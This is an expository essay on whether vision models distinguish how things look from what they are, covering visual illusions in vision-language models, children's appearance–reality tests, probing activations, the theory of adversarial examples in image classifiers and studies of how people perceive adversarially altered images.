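# Whether machine perception distinguishes how things look from what they are

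## Appearance, reality and the ways to test for the difference

The Ebbinghaus illusion is a drawing of two equal circles, one surrounded by small circles and the other by large ones. Most adults see the circle with the small neighbours as bigger, and they still do after measuring both.

Psychologists have long used figures like this to study how people judge size, colour and shape. Computer scientists now also use them to test machines, including vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. A VLM that answers "the same size" is right about the Ebbinghaus circles, but it may not have registered their sizes. It may have learned the standard answer from the many texts that explain the figure, or it may give that answer for almost any pair of similar shapes. Telling these cases apart requires first clarifying what the question means.

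### Image, scene and look

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, discuss a picture of several cars in perspective. Each car covers the same area of the picture, though some stand further from the viewer than others. Which car is the largest? Someone with a ruler will answer that they are all the same size. Someone who takes the question to be about cars will pick the furthest one, and that is right too. An object's size in a picture depends on its real size and its distance:

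image size ∝ real size / distance

If two cars are equally tall in a picture and one is twice as far away, the farther one must be twice as tall in reality. It also looks larger to people.

There are three things to distinguish here: what we would measure in the image, what is true of the scene it depicts, and how the image looks to people. The cars come from *IllusionVQA*, a test set that Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues (2024) built from illusion images on the web. They meant each question to have one unambiguous answer, and for the cars they marked "the same size" as correct. A model that picked the far car would lose the point, even if it had worked out the scene correctly.

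Shinozaki and colleagues avoid the problem by using only flat, abstract figures. Two red circles among black ones depict nothing near or far, so there is no depicted scene to consider, only the image and how it looks. But such figures leave out the case that matters most in practice, where a system has to judge the size of a real car from its picture.

In what follows, the *actual property* is the one that measurement would find in the image or the scene. The *apparent property* is the one that a normal human observer would perceive, so researchers have to establish it by asking people. When Shinozaki and colleagues tested their drawings on 52 participants, only 28.9% saw the intended difference in their version of the Ponzo illusion, in which one of two equal lines should look longer, and they dropped it. People also differ in how they see the same figure. *Specific visual expertise reduces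 susceptibility to visual illusions* compared specialists in reading medical images with other people on Ebbinghaus figures whose circles differed in size. The specialists judged 49% of them correctly and the others 29%. The "correct" answer to how a figure looks is therefore the majority's answer, and that majority is larger for some figures than for others.

### The stick in water

Some philosophers have concluded from illusions that nobody ever directly sees an ordinary object. The usual example is a straight stick that looks bent when half of it is under water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) sets out the argument in steps, which can be applied to the stick as follows. It seems to the viewer that something is bent. Whenever something seems bent, something that really is bent is directly present to the viewer. The stick is straight, so the viewer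 does not directly see it. Illusions and ordinary seeing call for the same account, so the viewer never directly sees sticks at all. Many who accept this argument hold that we see mental items, called "sense data", which have the properties that the objects only seem to have.

Most of the controversy is about the second step. C. D. Broad defended it by asking why a penny should look elliptical, rather than some other shape, if nothing elliptical is before the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* credits the "adverbialists" with the reply that a pencil can look bent without anything being bent, in the world or in the mind. On their view, "looks bent" describes how someone sees the pencil, much as "a beautiful free kick" describes how a footballer kicks and not a thing he owns. The argument also has a logical gap, because a viewer who is aware of some bent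 item could still be aware of the stick.

The reply seems to establish that the circles can "look unequal" to a machine in the limited sense that it responds to them as it would to unequal circles. This does not require the machine to contain two unequal circles, and it leaves open whether the machine experiences anything.

### A sponge that looks like a rock

Flavell, Flavell and Green (1983), in *Development of the appearance--reality distinction*, tested whether preschool children could distinguish how an object looks from what it is. They showed each child an object that looked like a rock but turned out, when handled, to be a sponge. Then they asked what it looked like and what it really and truly was. Most children between four and five correctly answered that it looked like a rock and was a sponge, while most three-year-olds answered that it both looked like a sponge and was one.

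The test is a good one because it requires two different answers about one object, so a child who always names the thing itself, or always goes by looks, gets one of them wrong. Three-year-olds make both mistakes, depending on the subject. Moll and Tomasello (2011) recount in *Three-Year-Olds Understand Appearance and Reality* that children of this age insist that milk behind a red filter looks like milk, but when asked about colour, they answer that the liquid is red.

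Failure on the test is harder to interpret than success. Deák (2006), in *Do children really confuse appearance and reality?*, argues that many of the errors have nothing to do with appearances. Some preschoolers simply repeat their first answer when an adult asks two similar questions. When shown a square of fur with a bell on it and asked whether it is made of fur or a bell, and then whether it has fur or a bell, they give the same answer twice. Control tests of this kind shared up to 40% of their variance with the appearance–reality test after adjusting for age and verbal ability. A VLM asked two such questions in one conversation may also fail because it repeats its first answer.

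Moll and Tomasello ran two studies, each with 24 three-year-olds. In one, the child saw a real chocolate bar beside an eraser that looked like chocolate, and had to point to "the real, true chocolate" or to what "only looks like chocolate". The children were right 69% and 62% of the time, better than chance. In the other study, the child saw a single deceptive object and had to point to a sample of what it looked like or of what it really was. The children were right 64% of the time about what the object looked like, but only 34% of the time about what it was. If the children had only been repeating a correct first answer, both figures should have been near 50% and the order of the questions should have mattered, but the order made no difference. Moll and Tomasello conclude that three-year-olds can *take* a perspective, in the sense of working out which object fits a description, before they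 can *confront* two perspectives on the same thing.

### Three abilities

The research on children suggests a way to sort the claims that people make about machines. There are at least three abilities that someone might have in mind, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Accuracy**: getting the actual property right.
- **Reporting on request**: giving the actual property when the question is about what is so, and the apparent property when it is about looks.
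- **Representing the difference**: registering that this particular figure looks one way and is another, in a form the system can use, for instance to predict which new drawings will mislead people or to decide that a first impression needs checking.

A program that counts pixels can be accurate about size but can't report how things look or represent the difference between appearance and reality. It will always find the Ebbinghaus circles equal, but it contains nothing about how they look to anyone. Less obviously, a system could report both size and looks on request without representing the difference between them. It could work out each answer separately, with nothing connecting the two. Such a system would lack something close to what Moll and Tomasello call "confronting."

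Suppose a system answers two questions about the Ebbinghaus figure, choosing either circle or "the same" each time. The main patterns of answers are these.

| "Which circle is bigger?" | "Which circle looks bigger?" | Ability the answers fit | What else would produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | The one with small neighbours | Reporting on request, perhaps representing the difference | Recall of the standard explanation of the figure |
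| The same | The same | Accuracy | A habit of answering "the same" |
| The one with small neighbours | The one with small neighbours | None, though many adults without a ruler would answer this way | A choice based on the surrounding circles alone, or on a preferred side |
| The one with small neighbours | The same | None | Guessing, or a mix-up of the two questions |

A correct answer about size appears in two of the patterns, and as the last column shows, each can be explained without any comparison of the circles. A system could even answer both questions correctly from memory alone, because the textbook account of the illusion contains both answers. No pair of answers can establish that a system represents the difference between appearance and reality. In Flavell's test, a child answers both questions within moments, while the object is still in view. But a researcher can ask a VLM each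 question in a new conversation, where two unconnected processes could produce the same pair of answers.

An observer may also be accurate because the illusion is weak for them. Doherty, Campbell and colleagues, in *The Ebbinghaus illusion deceives adults but not young children*, asked people to point to whichever of two centre circles "looks bigger". The centre circles always differed in size. When the surrounding circles were misleading, four-year-olds chose the larger centre circle 76% of the time, five-year-olds 80%, ten-year-olds 62% and adults 46%. The four-year-olds scored 79% with no surrounding circles, so the misleading ones barely affected their accuracy. When the centres differed by 2%, adults were nearly always right if the surrounding circles helped and nearly always wrong if they misled, while the youngest children did about equally well either way. The four-year-olds outperformed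 adults on the misleading displays because the illusion was weaker for them, not because they were better at telling looks from facts.

Studies disagree about how much less the Ebbinghaus illusion affects young children than adults. *Developmental trends in susceptibility to perceptual illusions* reports that it did affect four-year-olds, and *The Development of Context-Sensitive Attention in Urban and Rural Brazil* reports an average effect of 4.9% for children aged five to seven and 7.5% for those aged twelve to fifteen. But the inference from accuracy fails even if the effect is only somewhat smaller in young children than in adults.

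Better designs make the rival explanations predict different answers. Shinozaki and colleagues drew *fake illusions*, which keep the famous layout but make the circle that looks larger really larger, so a model that answers "the same size" from memory is wrong. They also drew *control images* without the *illusion inducers*, the parts of the figure (here the surrounding circles) that make another part look different from what it is. If a model errs on the full figure but not on its control, the inducers probably caused the error. Such tests still have limits. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) found that recent models answered "looks" and "actually" questions differently, but could not tell whether the answers reflected the picture or learned descriptions of how such figures look.

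### Classifiers, VLMs, activations and probes

What a test can show also depends on the kind of system. An *image classifier* gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "sponge" or "rock". It takes in the picture as a grid of numbers, usually three for the colour of each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, for instance replacing negative totals with zero. The last layer produces a score for every label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. In training, developers run many labelled pictures through the classifier while an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right labels score higher.

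Training of this kind rewards the use of any helpful *cue*, a feature of the input that usually accompanies some property and can be used to infer it. If nearly all the rocks in the training pictures are grey and rough, a model can learn to label grey, rough things "rock". A standard classifier also gives only one answer per picture. Nobody can ask it separately what the sponge looks like and what it is, so its labels can at best be evidence of accuracy.

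A VLM can be asked both questions. In the common design, a *vision encoder* cuts the image into small patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). Many VLMs use an encoder from CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. A connecting network converts the image vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and question together and produces its answer a piece at a time. Errors can arise in the encoder, which may lose a fine difference. The 2% difference in the experiment by Doherty and colleagues came to two pixels, and a patch is often fourteen pixels wide or more. Errors can also arise in the language model, whose output may follow its training text about Ebbinghaus circles even when the vectors carry the difference.

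To find out which, researchers look at *activations*, the numbers that the layers produce for a particular input. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on these activations to test what information they carry. For the circles, researchers would record a layer's activation vector **a** for a few thousand drawings, label each drawing by which circle is really larger, and fit a vector **w** and a number *b* so that the sign of **w**·**a** + *b* predicts the label. If the probe also predicts the labels of drawings left out of the fitting, the layer carries information about which circle is really larger.

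In ordinary drawings the larger circle also looks larger, so a probe fitted only to those could be detecting either actual or apparent size. The drawings therefore have to include illusions, and people have to supply the labels for which circle looks larger. A probe can also succeed using information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. To check for this, researchers alter the activations, for example by shifting **a** along **w**, and see whether the answer changes.

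## How adversarial examples work and what explains them

Unlike an illusion, which misleads people, an *adversarial example* misleads a model. Someone alters an input, usually very slightly, and the model misclassifies it, though people see nothing wrong. In the best-known case, a classifier correctly labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after researchers add a pattern too faint to see. The altered photograph still shows a panda and still looks like one to people, so the model's label matches neither what the photograph shows nor how it looks.

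Formally, let f be a classifier and **x** an image, written as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. An adversarial example is an image **x** + **δ** for which

f(**x** + **δ**) ≠ f(**x**), with ‖**δ**‖ ≤ ε

ε caps the size of the change. The most common measure of size is the largest change to any one number. With ε = 1/255, every colour value can change by at most one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. The other common measure is the Euclidean length of **δ**, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), which lets an attacker make a large change to a few pixels. A *targeted* attack has to produce one particular wrong label. The definition also assumes that the change doesn't alter the true class. That is safe with one colour step, but with a large enough ε an attacker could turn the image into a picture of a gibbon, and the label "gibbon" would be correct.

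Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and for every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

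Random noise is much less effective at fooling a classifier than changes crafted to mislead it. One classifier still identified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after random noise had made them almost unreadable to people, but crafted changes about a sixteenth as large made it wrong every time. Many of the crafted images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. Digits altered to fool one small network misled another 20.3% of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise never did. Some crafted images even fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures, so the errors could not all be accidents of one network's training.

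### Many small pushes in one direction

Why should so small a change matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only arithmetic. Take the simplest classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = **w**·**x** + *b*

Adding **δ** to the image changes the score by **w**·**δ** = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the largest increase comes from raising every input whose weight is positive by ε and lowering every input whose weight is negative by ε. In symbols, δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). Each product is then ε|wᵢ|, and nothing cancels:

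change in score = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·*m*·n

where *m* is the average absolute weight. The cap on each number stays the same however large the image is, but the total grows with n.

A typical photograph classifier takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and each colour value changes by at most one step, so ε is 1/255. Changes crafted to lower the score can then reduce it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of "panda" (the logarithm of the probability of "panda" divided by the probability of everything else), that drop takes the model from 95% sure of a panda to 5%. Random noise fails to do this because steps of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out. If the weights are equal in size, the typical total is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015, which is nearly 400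 times smaller.

A deep network has no single list of weights from input to output, so an attacker uses its *gradient* instead. The gradient lists how much a tiny increase in each input number would raise or lower the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The attacker then changes every input number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It works to the extent that the network behaves like a linear model over small distances. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white and stay readable after the change, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a purely linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, so the effect doesn't require a deep network.

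The linear account explains why a small change to an image is enough to change a model's classification, but it explains much less about what the weights respond to in the image. Later explanations differ on that point.

### Training against attacks

The obvious defence is to train the network on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues based half of the loss on ordinary images and half on attacked copies, which they regenerated as the network changed. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%, so the network has to be trained on changes in the harmful directions.

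*Adversarial training* now usually involves two nested searches. For each image, the inner search looks for the change within ε that raises the loss most, and the outer search adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The inner search is usually projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

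In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network both ways on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
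| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

These are research networks built for comparison, and their robustness isn't the best anyone reached in 2026. They show the usual tradeoff of adversarial training, which lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about six points. In return, it gave a great deal of protection against small changes, though it failed against larger ones. The accuracy figures for attacked images are upper limits, since a better search for harmful changes can only lower them.

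### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the harmful directions correspond to real patterns in the data. A classifier can learn cues that people can't see. A dog's ears are one cue to the label "dog", but a faint statistical pattern across thousands of pixels could be another, and neither is more natural to a classifier.

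Their definitions make this precise for two classes, say dogs (y = +1) and cats (y = −1). A *feature* is any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled so that over the dataset it has mean 0 and variance 1. It is *useful* if it goes with the label on average:

E[y·g(**x**)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly useful* if it still goes with the label after an attacker has done the worst that the limit allows:

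E[min over **δ** of y·g(**x** + **δ**)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *useful non-robust feature* meets the usefulness condition, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. Standard training does not penalize a model for using such features, because nobody attacks the training pictures.

To test whether these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose another class at random, and altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled it to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog to any person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Ordinary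 training gave 95.3% and 96.6%.

A second version of the experiment addressed the possibility that the alterations had let in a little visible evidence. It made the visible evidence misleading by giving every class one fixed wrong label, so that all the dogs, for example, became "cats". A network that learned from what people can see would call every test dog a cat and score close to zero, but the trained network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. When Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10, they got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second, lower but still far above chance.

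Another worry is that the new network got its information from the old one. The wrong labels came from a classifier that had learned from correctly labelled pictures, and Wallace argued in a published reply that this was a case of *distillation*, in which information leaks from one model into another. Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried the information. They seem right at least that something people can't see predicts the class. The philosopher Cameron Buckner recounts the exchange in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020).

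If that something belongs to the pictures themselves, the gibbon error looks less foolish. The model tracks a regularity that really holds in its training images, and the attacker has planted the gibbon version of it in a picture of a panda. The model is right that the cue is there and wrong about the animal. It would be misleading to call this confusing appearance with reality, since the cue is no part of how the picture looks to anyone. (How far people can guess the labels that machines give to such images is a separate matter.)

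Some adversarial examples work differently. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on the original also shifted the copies' outputs. If it did, they treated the attack as using features of the data. If not, they called it an *adversarial bug*, a flaw specific to one set of weights. For a standard network at ε = 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks barely shifted the copies' outputs. At 8/255, almost none were bugs.

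Images that exploit bugs, built to fool one network but not its copies, also behave differently from ordinary adversarial images. A new network trained on them learned almost nothing, scoring 11.3% and 7.8% in the two versions of the mislabelling experiment. When the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured these images, the attacked network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time after the same changes. So the features account explains most attacks at the larger sizes, but a good share of the errors at small sizes come from bugs.

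### Signal, noise or artefact

A pattern that predicts the label may not be a feature of the world itself. Buckner points out that scientists recognize a third possibility besides signal and noise, the *artefact*, which is a systematic, repeatable pattern produced by the way an instrument processes its input. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, though the horn itself doesn't change. The drop is useful evidence about the train's speed, and it misleads only a listener who thinks the horn has changed.

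Buckner's closest parallel to a neural network is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. It might help someone timing a heartbeat, but could lead to a serious mistake if they used the voltage to set a pacemaker. Buckner suggests that non-robust features may likewise be predictive but partly a product of the network's own transformations.

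He weighs this against the possibility that networks detect real patterns that humans can't. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people can't.

To decide between the two, Buckner proposes finding out which design choices produce which features, much as engineers traced the checkerboard patterns in some computer-generated images to a particular operation in the network that generated them. He also proposes *triangulation*, which sociologists use when none of their methods is fully trustworthy. If many independent methods find the same feature, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

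By that standard the evidence is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues found that several network designs could learn from the mislabelled pictures, and that the designs that learned most from them were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often. This is evidence for a shared pattern, but all of those networks learned the same way, by matching pictures to labels.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested how useful non-robust features are to networks trained in different ways. They built pictures that carried only the non-robust features of a label-trained network, and used them to train other networks without labels. One type learned to match two altered copies of the same picture, another to fill in hidden patches, and a third to remove added noise. They then fitted a probe to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy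 that the same method reached with natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 0.791 of that accuracy under every method, while non-robust features fell to 0.307 under the worst. On a harder set of photographs, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Attacks likewise transferred well between different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same.

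Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. The artefact view predicts this sort of result, but the result doesn't prove that view. A network that never sees labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them, even if the pattern is in the photographs. A more direct test would describe one such pattern well enough to measure it without any network, then check whether it still predicts the class in photographs from other cameras. If it did, it would be hard to defend calling the pattern an artefact of the network.

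### Three features in two dimensions

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features, whatever their origin. Each feature corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of a network's activations. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but networks seem to store many more features than that, which is called *superposition*. This works because only a few features are active in any one picture, so the overlaps seldom matter. Superposition is nearly unavoidable in some places. For example, ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers.

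The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, with directions **v**₁, **v**₂ and **v**₃ of length 1 at 120° to each other. If the features are active with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the activation vector is **h** = a₁**v**₁ + a₂**v**₂ + a₃**v**₃. To read out feature 1, the next layer computes **v**₁·**h**. Since the cosine of 120° is −0.5,

readout of feature 1 = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

and likewise for the others. Raising any feature by 1 therefore changes the readout of each of the other two by −0.5.

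Suppose a picture activates only feature 1, with strength 1, and the next layer detects a feature only when its readout is above 0.75. An attacker who raises features 2 and 3 by 0.3 each lowers the readout of feature 1 from 1 to 0.7. The layer then fails to detect feature 1, even though its strength is still 1. With hundreds of overlapping features, the individual overlaps can be far smaller and still add up, as the small pushes did in the linear account. Natural pictures rarely activate the features in such combinations, so they rarely expose the weakness.

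Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy models that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled how many features a model stored by making the features rarer or more common. Models that packed features more densely were more vulnerable to adversarial examples, except for a dip in vulnerability where features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, made the models store fewer features.

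The evidence for ResNet-18 is weaker. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could only compare more and less robust versions. They measured superposition indirectly with *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's activations using a few features from a long list. The approximations were more accurate for the robust networks, which suggests that those networks' features overlap less. A strong attack raised the number of active features in the final stage from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, though an autoencoder might use extra features for any unusual input. Gorton and Lewis accept that there may be causes besides superposition.

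Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) report the most exact test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their toy task, each input number is evidence for some class, and the true class is the one with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the true class after every attack instead of assuming that it had stayed the same. From the model's weights, they derived the most efficient attack, which changes each input in proportion to how far its direction lines up with the difference between the target class's direction and the original class's. The attacks found by gradient search matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions give 0. When the model had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change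 that altered the model's answer also altered the true class.

The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between models. When the input features were independent, models trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced the models into nearly the same arrangement, and the transfer rate rose to 98%.

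Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects, such as a higher score for "ship" when the attack made the network classify a truck as a car. With two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89, but the network was only 58.7% accurate on ordinary pictures. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. A network without the narrow layer showed the effect strongly only under heavy regularisation, a penalty on large weights that squeezed its activations into fewer effective dimensions. The toy results establish that superposition can produce adversarial examples, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient, not necessary. It is still unknown how many of the adversarial examples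 in ordinary classifiers it explains.

Superposition and non-robust features are compatible explanations, but they explain the network's error differently. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, the network correctly detects a hidden cue that happens to mislead. In the three-feature example, unrelated features interfere with one the network has already detected, so it misreads that feature.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two explanations. He gave toy models 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the models drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tried, including two at which standard training dropped none. He concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store and so reduces overlap. But the result partly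 follows from the set-up. The strong features were 30 times the size of the weak ones, and because the attacks scaled with the whole input, a typical attack was several times larger than any weak feature could be. The models also reconstructed inputs rather than predicting labels, while Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature as one whose link to the label breaks under attack. The weak features that an attack easily overwhelms may not be the ones that predict a label such as "gibbon" in a real photograph.

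## What people see in adversarial images

The definition of an adversarial example assumes that people see no relevant change, but as late as 2018 nobody had tested this thoroughly. Human and machine vision differ in kind here if the patterns that fool a classifier mean nothing to people, but only in degree if those patterns push people towards the same wrong answers more weakly. The non-robust feature account allows both possibilities, since a cue could be either faint or invisible to people.

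### A glimpse and two wrong answers

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns to interrupt further processing (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). In each session, people chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog" or "spider" and "snake". The researchers altered the photographs to mislead ten networks at once, with the networks' input blurred roughly as the eye would blur it. In the main condition, they changed each colour value by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice.

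People made more errors on adversarial images than on control images with the same pattern added upside down. The controls were needed because any noise makes a picture harder to recognize. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported the experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the gap at between four and nine percentage points.

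In another condition, with changes of up to 40 steps, neither available answer was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Loss of image quality alone would not favour either label, but people chose the targeted one more often than chance for all three pairs of classes.

Someone who plainly sees an aeroplane still has to press one of two buttons, and a trace of doglike texture may decide which one they press. A forced choice can therefore show that people are sensitive to a pattern without showing that they mistook the aeroplane for a dog. With unlimited time, people generally named the objects correctly. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-or-dog task this way, the error rate was 13.5% on altered pictures and 8.9% on controls. The researchers accept that the pattern may have hidden useful parts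 of the animal.

### Guessing what the machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) report eight experiments with 1,800 participants, most of whom had to guess which label a machine had mistakenly given to a strange picture. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels "bagel" or "pinwheel". Given the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's 74% of the time. With 48 labels on the screen, 88% of people did better than chance, and 90% did when asked "What is this?"

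The last two figures show how many people beat chance, not how many answers matched the network's, and a person needed only two matches in 48 to beat chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have met that threshold. On average, people agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, compared with the 2% expected from guessing.

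Dujmović and colleagues then made the alternatives harder to rule out. For an image with a glowing orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano", they offered people "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain such a curve. Over ten such images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. People had mostly been ruling out labels that didn't fit, whereas the network was over 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 classes available.

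Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, even in a forced choice. They suggested that the limits of human eyesight might explain this, rather than a difference in how people and networks recognize objects. Some such alterations are too small for a monitor to display. But eyesight can't be the whole explanation. Dujmović and colleagues point out that networks also fail when an object appears in a new colour or pose, changes that people see clearly and disregard.

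### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of only 2 to 16 colour steps and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, each altered towards a different class. For example, one copy of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks and more like a truck in others, so a general preference for the sharper or noisier copy would cancel out.

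At two colour steps, people chose the copy that the attack predicted 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. A simple model of choice gives a sense of the difference. Suppose each copy produces an impression of "catness" that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the person picks the copy with the stronger impression. If the copies differ by *d* on average, then

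probability of the predicted choice = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 52% implies a *d* of about 0.07, and 85.3% implies about 1.5, some twenty times more.

A shift of 0.07 can affect which of two near-identical omelette pictures people choose, but it is most unlikely to make them mistake an omelette for a cat. When people classified single altered pictures, they made few errors even at 16 steps. Veerabadran and colleagues call the omelette the *predominant signal* and the added pattern the *subordinate* one. Both copies contain the same predominant signal, so it gives people no basis for choosing between them. In a standard network, the subordinate signal often determines the classification even when the two signals compete. The difference between people and networks looks like one of degree, though a very large one.

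### Changes made with robust networks

Images altered using adversarially trained networks affect people much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs, then showed 119 people the altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each. People chose among nine kinds of animal, including the one in the original photograph. The changes had a Euclidean length of at most 30, while two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130.

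At the largest change, 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the change targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made with a standard network had almost no effect, and blending in part of a photograph of the target animal had almost none either. Results varied little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Changing people's answers still took about twice as large a change as changing those of a separately trained robust network.

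These people rejected the right answer when it was available, which is better evidence that their perception changed than a choice between two wrong labels would be. But they may not have been mistaken. An altered photograph no longer records a real scene, as Elsayed and colleagues note, so it is unclear what would make "dog" the true answer once most people see a bird. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks also produce pictures that fool people, and concludes that the original labels no longer fit those pictures. On that view, the attack has changed what the picture shows as well as how it looks.

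The transfer to people also does not show that robust networks draw the same boundaries between categories as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to make it disagree with another classifier, while the majority choice of the other people matched them at least 85% of the time.

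The near-chance scores are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. Two of the classifiers disagreed about each picture, so any human answer agreed with exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average about 50%. A classifier with humanlike boundaries would still have scored clearly higher than the others, and none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

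### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos hold in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) that people have no adversarial examples in the strict sense. They made a standard network label a photograph of bananas "African crocodile" by changing each colour value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their *crocodile conjecture* is that no change that small could make a person do the same. They say they would love to be proven wrong by a test in which a person chooses between "banana" and "crocodile" with the picture at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

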